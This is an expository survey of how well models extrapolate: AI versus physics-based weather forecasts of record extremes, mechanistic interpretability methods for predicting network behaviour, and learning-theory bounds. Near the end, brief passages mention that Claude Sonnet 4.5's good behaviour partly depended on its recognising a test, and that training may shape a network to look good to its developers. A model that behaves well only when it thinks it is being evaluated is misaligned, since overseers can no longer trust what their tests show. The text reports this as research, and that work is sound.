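Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Beyond the record*. A forecast of the average takes into account all the outcomes that were possible at the time. Selecting the cases that turned out extreme discards the lower outcomes, so the average of the rest must be higher than the forecast. Raising the threshold for extreme cases discards the lowest of those that remain, so the gap widens or stays the same.

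Selecting cases in this way can also reward a worse forecaster. Someone who forecasts 42°C every day has a mean squared error of 9 over all 100 days, compared with 5 for the ideal forecast of 40°C. On the record-breaking days alone, the 42°C forecast has an error of 1, while the ideal forecast still has an error of 5. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Forecasters who are judged only on days when something extreme happened have an incentive to predict extremes too often.

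The example explains why errors grow with the margin, but not why HRES underpredicted less than the learned models. Producing a single simulated future rather than an average doesn't by itself account for HRES's smaller error. A forecaster who picked one of the four temperatures at random each day would also average 40°C on the record-breaking days, 2 degrees too low. HRES must have either had more information about the days that broke records or forecast extremes more readily.

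Zhang and colleagues anticipated the dilemma and tested for it. They selected the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, so that false alarms counted too. HRES still had smaller errors, although there were far fewer of these cases. They also varied the threshold for predicting a record and compared how well the models separated records from non-records, and HRES again did better.

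However, developers had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on weather from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year 2020. Zhang and colleagues found the same underprediction in this model, even though its training data included the 2020 records. This counts against the explanation that the records were too unfamiliar. Training on averages would produce the underprediction whether or not the training data included that weather.

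In a later paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the scoring in more detail. They started HRES and three learned models from the same weather data in 2022 and checked them against the same data. They again found that HRES generally had the smallest errors on observed records. It missed 47% of the heat records, compared with 70% to 82% for the learned models. But it also forecast about 1.5 heat records for every one that occurred, and 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms, compared with 29% to 50% for the learned models.

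HRES therefore did forecast heat records more often. This does not explain its cold and wind results, since it forecast close to the right number of those records and still missed fewer than the learned models. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that counts false alarms as well as misses, HRES did worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which would make it a poor choice for a warning service that is more concerned about misses.

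Researchers can also compare the models after correcting each one's habitual errors. If a model's forecasts of 38°C are often followed by 40°C, a forecaster who knows this can still use them to warn of a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted every model's forecasts into probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested. The study fitted the correction to the same year it used for scoring, so the result measures the information in the forecasts rather than the accuracy users would have obtained at the time. In the 2022 comparison, a similar correction left HRES ahead at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones.

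### Forecasting the chance of a record

In the example with four temperatures, the average of 40°C is the best single forecast, but the forecaster should also report a 50% chance of breaking the record. Weather services estimate such chances with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible futures. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had 50 forecasts, each starting from slightly different conditions. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, often of several dozen forecasts. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported in June that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke suspected these newer models would have similar trouble with extrapolation. Two studies tested these learned models in October.

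Both used proper scores, which are penalties designed so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a record and 0 for no record. Suppose the true chance of a record is 20%. Someone who reports 20% has an expected penalty of:

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

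Reporting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and reporting 0% gives 0.20. If only the record-breaking days were scored, the best report would be 100%, so the score would no longer be proper.

To judge severity as well, the researchers added up the Brier penalties for every threshold beyond the old record, such as exceeding it by one degree or by two. This tail score includes every day so that it also penalizes forecasts that give a high chance of record heat on an ordinary day.

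Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' tail scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, their advantage for heat was only 2% to 10%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two learned ensembles on a finer grid, also for 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

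In Wessel and colleagues' study, 39% to 45% of the observed heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two learned ensembles. For London on 19 July 2022, every physics-based member was below the observed temperature even in a forecast made twelve hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave that temperature a substantial probability.

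The learned models did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four learned ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based one on wind records. The fourth, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. At ten days, for records exceeded by large margins, two of the first three were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. One of these two, Google's WeatherNext 2, forecast such extreme winds about five times as often as they occurred.

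A better overall score for heat also does not mean better forecasts of the heat records that happened. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it is different from predicting the events themselves. For cold that broke the record by a large margin, the model did forecast the actual records better, with about half the physics-based ensemble's error in the tail score.

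### When the reference data change the winner

To calculate any of these errors, researchers need to know the weather in every grid cell. Many cells have no weather station, so they use estimates that combine observations with a physics-based model. Two such estimates are ERA5, made with an older version of ECMWF's model on cells of about 31 km, and the starting conditions for HRES, on cells of about 9 km. The two often disagree about extremes. On a common coarse grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues found 7,754 heat records for 2020 in ERA5 and 4,102 in the HRES data, with 2,548 in both.

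They then checked the same two-day forecasts against each estimate. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) on the records identified using ERA5.

| Model | Heat, checked against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, checked against HRES data (°C) | Wind, checked against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, checked against HRES data (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
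| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES has either the largest or the smallest error, depending on which estimate is treated as the truth. The ranking for heat also reversed when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in which both HRES and a learned model forecast a record, so the earlier check against the forecaster's dilemma does not settle the ranking. For wind, HRES has the smallest error in both columns, and also when they used the HRES data to identify the records. The evidence for a weakness in the learned single forecasts is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature. Averaging may be part of the reason, because it smooths out sharp peaks in wind.

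The probabilistic results also depend on the reference data. The heat results from Van Velthoven and colleagues above used ERA5. Against the HRES data, three of their four ensembles generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold, although most did better than it at larger margins. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES data for their main results, and their two models had been tuned to those data. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores than their models for record heat at some lead times. In both studies, the models did best against the kind of data they had been trained on or tuned to.

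Weather stations offer a more independent check, although their readings also feed into both estimates. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and found that, about three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 7% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The learned ensembles missed 50% to 52% of the station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The learned models therefore still did better on heat in 2022, but all the ensembles predicted records at individual stations much worse than the main comparison suggested.

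### Local records and global novelty

All these studies define records separately for each place. When London reached 40°C in July 2022, the temperature was new for London, but a network's global training data already included many such days from hotter countries. Conversely, a combination of wind, pressure and moisture may be unlike anything in the training data even if none of them breaks a record.

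A model's exposure to extremes also depends on its training period. Wessel and colleagues identified records by comparison with the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the "record" temperatures may therefore have been within its training range even at that location. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021.

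Learned models can apparently apply what they learn in one region to another. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and GraphCast forecast the event up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the researchers who studied this case attributed the success to similar weather patterns elsewhere in the training data, an effect they called "translocation". Sun and colleagues' experiment with cyclones also suggests this. When they removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the network kept some ability to forecast them there, but it failed when they removed strong cyclones everywhere.

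A rainfall experiment suggests that the limit may not apply to every learned model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates possible storms from their initial rainfall. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and the network still generated many storms in the withheld range of duration and intensity. But generating such a storm is easier than forecasting when and where one will occur, and the developers had set the network to produce a storm of the extreme type.

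The claim that physics-based models extrapolate and learned models do not is therefore too simple. Learned models can forecast values beyond the local record. GraphCast's two-day forecasts for 2020 included 3,888 heat records on Van Velthoven and colleagues' grid, and two of their four learned ensembles predicted heat far beyond the old records more than twice as often as it occurred. The cyclone experiment supports a narrower claim, that at least some learned models need training examples of comparable strength from somewhere in the world.

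The physics-based models did not extrapolate reliably either. Physical laws still hold on a record-breaking day, but a forecast also depends on its starting conditions and on simplified formulas. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the share of heat records hotter than every ensemble member fell to between 9% and 16%. Correcting for past errors thus improved forecasts of new extremes, even for a physics-based model. But the corrected ensemble still did worse than the learned ensembles on the study's main proper scores.

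These comparisons have also extended the tested range of both kinds of model, mostly to temperatures and winds a little beyond local records. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured larger margins in standard deviations of a month's most extreme value from year to year. In 2022, ERA5 contained 5,129 cases of record-breaking heat over land, but only 28 broke the record by more than two standard deviations, and four by more than two and a half. Some of those cases probably belonged to the same heatwave. Both kinds of model therefore have almost no track record at such margins. Forecasts of still greater extremes, including those in climate projections, have to rely more on physics, even though the simplified formulas have not been tested there either.

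## Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from a model's internal mechanism

Nobody writes the rules inside a trained neural network, such as a learned weather model. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to recover these rules from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

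### A network understood in full

The best-known success involves a small network that does arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that adds whole numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The researchers trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after long training it also added nearly all the others correctly.

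They found that the network adds by rotation. For a given frequency k, it converts each number a into the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. These two values mark a point on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network does this with a standard formula from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. Each possible answer c then receives a score:

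cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its largest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the correct answer always has the highest score. The network added the scores from five frequencies. The table shows the calculation for 70 + 60, with the correct answer and two wrong ones. It counts the five frequencies equally, although the real network gave them somewhat different weights.

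| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 barely separates 17 from 25, since 25 scores 0.998, but the other four frequencies separate them more clearly. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see how its output changes. Performance collapsed when they removed the five frequencies but did not get worse when they removed all the others.

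This explanation covers every pair, including the 70% that were missing from the training data. Its use for extrapolation is limited, because a computer can test all 12,769 pairs in moments and the network cannot represent a number above 112. An explanation of one network may also fail for similar networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the design led networks to learn a different algorithm for the same sums.

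### From an explanation to a proof

Researchers can judge an explanation more strictly by using it to prove something about the network. Jason Gross and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for 151 small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on every one would prove exactly how accurate it is, but this becomes impractical for longer lists.

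A proof can be shorter if it uses the mechanism. A transformer contains attention heads, components that set how much weight each part of the input receives. In these networks, attention gives the most weight to the largest number, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. For each possible largest number, the proof calculates the most attention the smaller numbers could receive. If the copying step would still give the right answer, the proof covers every list with that largest number without running the network on any of them.

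Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies for guaranteeing a model's accuracy. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. A proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible, so a poor explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This makes a proof safer than an informal explanation that only sounds right.

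The same feature limits the method, because trained networks contain many small irregularities that no explanation accounts for, and the worst-case allowances for them add up from step to step until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues identified this as the main obstacle. Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to a harder part of a modular-addition network, the layer that applies a nonlinear function to its inputs, but the network was still very small.

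### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, aims to estimate a network's behaviour by analysing its weights. The estimates should be accurate on average, which is a less demanding goal than proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the guiding rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

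An example from Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict this rule is. Suppose a network takes strings of n bits, so it has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The centre's method would give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero, because nothing known about the network's structure connects those 100 inputs with the rest. The estimate can rise to 1 only if someone explains why the output is always 1.

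Although a random sample is normally good evidence about the inputs it came from, refusing to generalise from samples is expected to help in estimating rare events. In another of the centre's examples, a disaster requires three conditions that each hold for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a disaster is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately would take about three million samples in total, compared with about 10¹⁸ to observe the disaster directly.

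The most developed result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a nonlinear function to the results. The researchers studied MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. To estimate a network's average output, their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any particular input. The description consists of averages, correlations and higher-order statistics that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of these statistics takes more computation and usually gives a better estimate.

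In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, although Wu and colleagues show that the method should outperform sampling again in wider networks.

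The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. That many samples will usually contain no events much rarer than one in 5,695, so sampling can't usefully estimate their probability. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the method's estimates were typically within 30% of the true value. Unlike Jones and colleagues' way of forecasting rare outputs, this method doesn't require fitting a line to observed queries, but it does require a complete mathematical description of the inputs.

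The method also has good guarantees only for random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation would have to account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the Alignment Research Center had earlier found that methods using a network's internals could beat simple sampling, before it moved to random networks to develop the theory. The centre's researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single substantial example of how to find learned structure and use it in an estimate.

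Analysing the weights also cannot replace observing the world. The same researcher notes that nobody can calculate how often people will ask a chatbot for homework help. The centre is willing to estimate this from samples because training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. Even with a perfect estimator, someone would therefore still have to specify which inputs the network will receive in new conditions.

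### Predicting which answers are wrong

Other researchers have used partial explanations of trained language models to predict the models' errors. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called counterfactual simulation, which predicts whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar question is correct. The paper mainly studies Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights.

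One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The method has four steps:

1. Write a simple description of how the model solves the task. Here, the model checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true.
2. Find where the activations carry each intermediate result. A search program looks for a part of the activations that can be copied from one question to another and changes the answer as the description predicts.
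3. Give the model the unfamiliar question and record that part of its activations.
4. Copy the recorded part into the model's processing of several familiar questions, and measure how reliably the answers change as they should. A high score predicts that the answer to the unfamiliar question is correct.

An unfamiliar question might ask whether an item that costs 7 lira falls between 5 and 10 lira. In a familiar question, the bounds are $5 and $10, the item costs $3, and the model answers no. Copying the result "above the lower bound" from the lira question into the dollar question should change that answer to yes. If it does, the model has apparently worked out that result for the lira question in its usual way. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its lira answer in some other way, which is less likely to be right.

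Huang and colleagues compared methods by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Their five tasks were picking out a name in a sentence, comparing prices, recalling facts, answering exam questions in 57 subjects and following an instruction. They altered each task in two ways, for example by adding typing errors, changing the language or rephrasing the question.

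On the price task with ordinary questions, the best method was a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations at the last word of the prompt whether an answer would be correct. It scored 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86. The model's own confidence in its answer fell from 0.79 to 0.63. Anyone choosing a method by its results on ordinary questions would therefore have picked one that failed under the new conditions. Across all ten alterations, counterfactual simulation did best in eight and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

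The method depends on a good description of the task. For the exam questions, the researchers could describe only the multiple-choice format, and on unaltered questions the method did slightly worse than the model's confidence. When they lengthened the prompts in the instruction task, confidence in the answer words scored 0.93 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86.

An internal part can also affect the answer strongly but predict errors poorly. This was true of some parts in the model's early layers, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly. A second method by Huang and colleagues measures how clearly the activations indicate one value of an intermediate result, without copying anything. It usually did worse than counterfactual simulation. When the name task changed language, for example, it scored 0.61 and counterfactual simulation scored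 0.997.

Nobody needs to know the correct answer to make these predictions, so they are useful where a track record is missing. However, the model has to process the unfamiliar question first. The method can therefore warn a user about a particular answer, and it could be applied to a batch of invented questions, but it can't forecast how the model will handle a kind of question that nobody has thought of. The altered tasks also tested only mild extrapolation. The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points, and its usual mechanism still worked most of the time.

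### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from its activity on ordinary ones is harder. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that they trained to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid.

Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `(()`. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as `)(`, which has equal numbers but is not nested. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but 66 of them followed the counting rule on every new string,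 while 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the new strings.

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would follow by examining its attention heads. In the string `())(`, the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and 0. The count turns negative at the third bracket because that bracket has nothing to close. In some networks, an attention head consistently gave such violations more attention than other positions, or consistently less. The counting rule doesn't require locating these violations, so the researchers expected networks with these heads to follow the nesting rule.

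The prediction was fairly accurate. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. However, about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

Training settings predicted the rule better than the attention heads did when the combination of settings was familiar, but worse when it was new. A statistical model given only a network's depth, width and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training) predicted the rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. Li and colleagues then tested both predictors on networks whose combination of depth and weight decay was missing from the data used to fit the statistical model. The AUC-ROC fell to 0.54 for the training settings, which is close to guessing, and to 0.73 for the heads.

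A similar link appeared across 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Given *My dog who doesn't sing does dance*, a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces *Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?*, while one that moves the main verb's auxiliary correctly produces *Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?* Both rules fit the training examples. Models with an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary were more likely to follow the correct rule on new sentences, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

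### Whether a predictive sign has to be a cause

Li and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns that predicted behaviour also caused it. They disabled these patterns in the bracket networks by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Some networks had heads that consistently gave violations more attention on the new strings. After the ablation, these networks followed the nesting rule less often, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply it.

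The unexpected result involved heads that Li and colleagues call sign-matching, which attend to violations if the string's last bracket is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it is not. Networks with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but ablating the heads made them follow it more often. The presence of the heads therefore predicted rule-following even though the heads themselves reduced it. In the question-forming models, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

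This reversal depends on how the researchers classified the heads. It appeared when they sorted them by behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on ordinary strings, the only data a forecaster would have, disabling either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less. The classifications differ because heads can change roles. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. Li and colleagues claim only to have shown that prediction and cause can diverge, not that they generally do.

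Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave. This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted a single model's individual answers by examining its activations on each unfamiliar question. Li and colleagues predicted the general rule that each of many networks would follow, without looking at the networks' activity on unfamiliar strings.

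Comparing many networks can reveal features that indicate what a network has learned without causing its behaviour. Suppose that networks which learn the nesting rule often develop sign-matching heads as a by-product. Such a head would then be evidence that a network had learned the rule, whatever the head does now. But a researcher would have to examine many networks to discover this link, and would have to assume that the next network resembles them. A researcher with only one network lacks this evidence, so a causal test on that network becomes more important.

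The studies disagree about whether prediction requires causal evidence. Li and colleagues have a counterexample to that requirement, at least for small networks. Their results also count against assuming that a component found on ordinary inputs will have the same function on new ones. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this assumption because it checks the relevant part of the activations again for every new question.

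### A failure predicted from the mechanism

A causal explanation is more convincing if it leads to a prediction that nobody would otherwise have made. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give an example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the width of earlier lines.

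The researchers traced the count to attention heads that attend to the previous line break. These heads could also attend to the characters @@, which often appear in records of changes to computer code. This suggested that inserting @@ into ordinary prose would disturb the count, and when the researchers tried it, the model predicted line breaks less accurately. Li and colleagues describe the result as a visual illusion for the model, and as a case where inspecting attention patterns led the researchers to a specific failure that confirmed the causal explanation.

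Few people would have included @@ in a test of line breaks, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the failure that the researchers found by studying the mechanism. But this success is limited to one narrow skill. An explanation can suggest where to look for failures, but finding none shows little unless the explanation is nearly complete.

### What an explanation checked in range can miss

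The main objection to all this work is that researchers mostly check their explanations on ordinary inputs, and may overlook parts of a network that matter only on others. Suppose a network computes g by adding two parts, one that returns x and one that returns 0.1(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5). Disabling the second part has no effect when x is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so a researcher who tried ablations only at those values would conclude that the part does nothing and that the network computes f. But when x is 6, the second part adds 12 to the output.

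Li and colleagues may have found a real example. Of the 30 one-layer networks they trained without weight decay, 18 judged the new strings almost entirely by their first symbol, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would have accepted about half of the invalid ones. The heuristic therefore could not be detected from the networks' test results, and appeared only on strings unlike the training data.

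Many one-layer networks appeared to use this heuristic at some stage of training. Li and colleagues suspect that some of them retain it as a leftover circuit, which the finished network suppresses on ordinary strings but not on new ones. The 60 one-layer networks they trained with weight decay all followed the counting rule, which fits the idea that weight decay removes unneeded circuits. But the researchers discovered the heuristic by testing the networks on new strings and have not located the circuit that would explain it.

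In the ablations, spreading attention evenly lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so the effect on ordinary strings was a poor guide to the effect on new ones. One possible reason is that the networks contain backup circuits that work on ordinary strings but fail on new ones.

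Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that ablations are hard to interpret even on ordinary inputs, because the rest of the system reacts to the damage. When researchers temporarily silence a region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The temporary disruption reflects the shock to other regions as well as the function of the silenced one. Parts of a language model can likewise compensate for a disabled attention head, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues conclude that showing that a component affects behaviour is different from knowing what it computes, and predictions about new inputs require the latter.

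One reply from defenders of the mechanistic approach is to examine the weights as well as the activity on chosen inputs, because the extra part of g is present in the weights even at values where it contributes nothing. A proof like the one Gross and colleagues wrote must account for every part of the network on every input it covers, so a dormant part would weaken the guarantee rather than go undetected. This is the best reply in principle, but so far it works only for very small networks and for inputs that someone can define exactly.

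Reading the weights could also fail to reveal the rule a network follows. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights might hide a rule in the same way. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to record structure as training creates it, instead of looking for it only in the finished weights. No one has yet shown that this works on a realistic network.

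Huang and colleagues' method checks on each new input whether the familiar mechanism is still at work, rather than assuming that it is. The check can reveal that the model has departed from its usual mechanism even if nobody knows what has replaced it. It would probably miss a dormant part of the model that leaves the monitored results intact and changes the answer later on.

Hu and colleagues recommend testing an explanation under many conditions to see which parts of it stay the same. They cite studies in which the algorithm remained fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. Forecasts should therefore rest on the algorithm rather than on particular attention heads. This also fits the role changes that Li and colleagues observed. But even an explanation that has held under many conditions is supported only by the conditions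 tested, so relying on it under new ones is again an extrapolation.

### How far the methods reach on large models

No one has an explanation of a large language model comparable to Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. It also says it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

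By mid-2024 researchers had used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks, to break the activations of models with billions of weights down into many simpler, interpretable features. A feature might be active when a text mentions a certain city. But Hu and colleagues report that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different individual features. Li and colleagues cite further studies in which the features depended heavily on the data used to find them, or influenced behaviour on one kind of input but not on another. A list of features therefore does not yet provide a rule that predicts behaviour under new conditions.

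Researchers can answer particular questions about a model with only partial knowledge of its mechanism. The line-break study and counterfactual simulation both used language models with practical uses. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and learned that some of the model's good behaviour depended on that activity, without needing a full account of the model. In each case, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to study and could check the effect of an intervention.

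The methods behind the strongest claims have been tried on the smallest networks. The proofs cover one-layer networks, and the Alignment Research Center's best estimates are for random weights and simple inputs. Li and colleagues expect their approach to become harder in larger models, where single attention heads matter less and nobody knows the possible rules in advance. Their approach also needs many trained networks to reveal which internal signs go with which behaviour, and few organisations could afford to train hundreds of copies of a large language model.

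## Why a trained network might continue a regularity past its data

Even when nobody can read the rule a trained network has learned, knowing how networks learn may give us a reason to expect one rule rather than another. Learning theory has several results of this kind, but each depends on an assumption about the world that we cannot fully check with the training data.

### No method is best for every function

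The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows why predicting beyond the data requires some assumption. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of five inputs, and a learning method has seen the correct values for three of them. Four rules fit those three values, because the other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A method that predicts 00 gets two values right if the truth is 00, one if it is 01 or 10, and none if it is 11. If all four rules count equally, it gets one of the two right on average. A method that predicts 11 has the same average, and so does tossing a coin.

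A method can therefore beat chance on unseen inputs only if some rules are more likely than others and the method tends to choose those. This preference among functions that fit the data is the method's inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that every learning method works better for some functions than for others, namely those it tends to learn from limited data. The theorem means that a good inductive bias for one subject may be a bad one for another. It is not an argument against extrapolation in general, because some functions are more likely than others in the real world.

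### A bound on the error under new conditions

Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), derived a limit on how badly a classifier can do on inputs from a new source. The classifier h belongs to some class of possible classifiers, such as all networks of a certain design. Leaving out allowances for finite samples, the bound is:

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + D + λ

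Ordinary tests measure the error on old inputs. D measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones for the classifiers in the class. Any two of these classifiers may disagree more or less often on the new inputs than on the old ones, and D is the largest such change for any pair. Estimating D requires examples of the new inputs, but not their correct answers. λ is the lowest total error, on old and new inputs together, that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

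To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose error rates on old and new inputs add up to λ. Whenever h is wrong about a new input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on new inputs is at most D higher than on old ones. On old inputs they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their old error rates. Therefore, h's error rate on new inputs is at most its error rate on old inputs plus D plus λ.

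Measuring λ requires correct answers from the new conditions, which someone who extrapolates doesn't have. Suppose the chemist's model only classifies molecules as binding or not, and a mutation of the virus reverses the correct answer for 30% of them. The molecules are the same as before, so D is zero. But any fixed classifier is wrong about each molecule in that 30% either before or after the mutation, so λ is at least 0.3. The chemist could check the test error and D and find nothing wrong.

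D can also make the bound useless. Suppose one classifier uses f and another uses g to predict whether a spring's stretch exceeds 10. They agree at loads of 1 to 5 and disagree at 6. If the new inputs are all loads of 6, D is 1, and the network could be wrong every time without violating the bound. A large network can represent many such pairs of classifiers.

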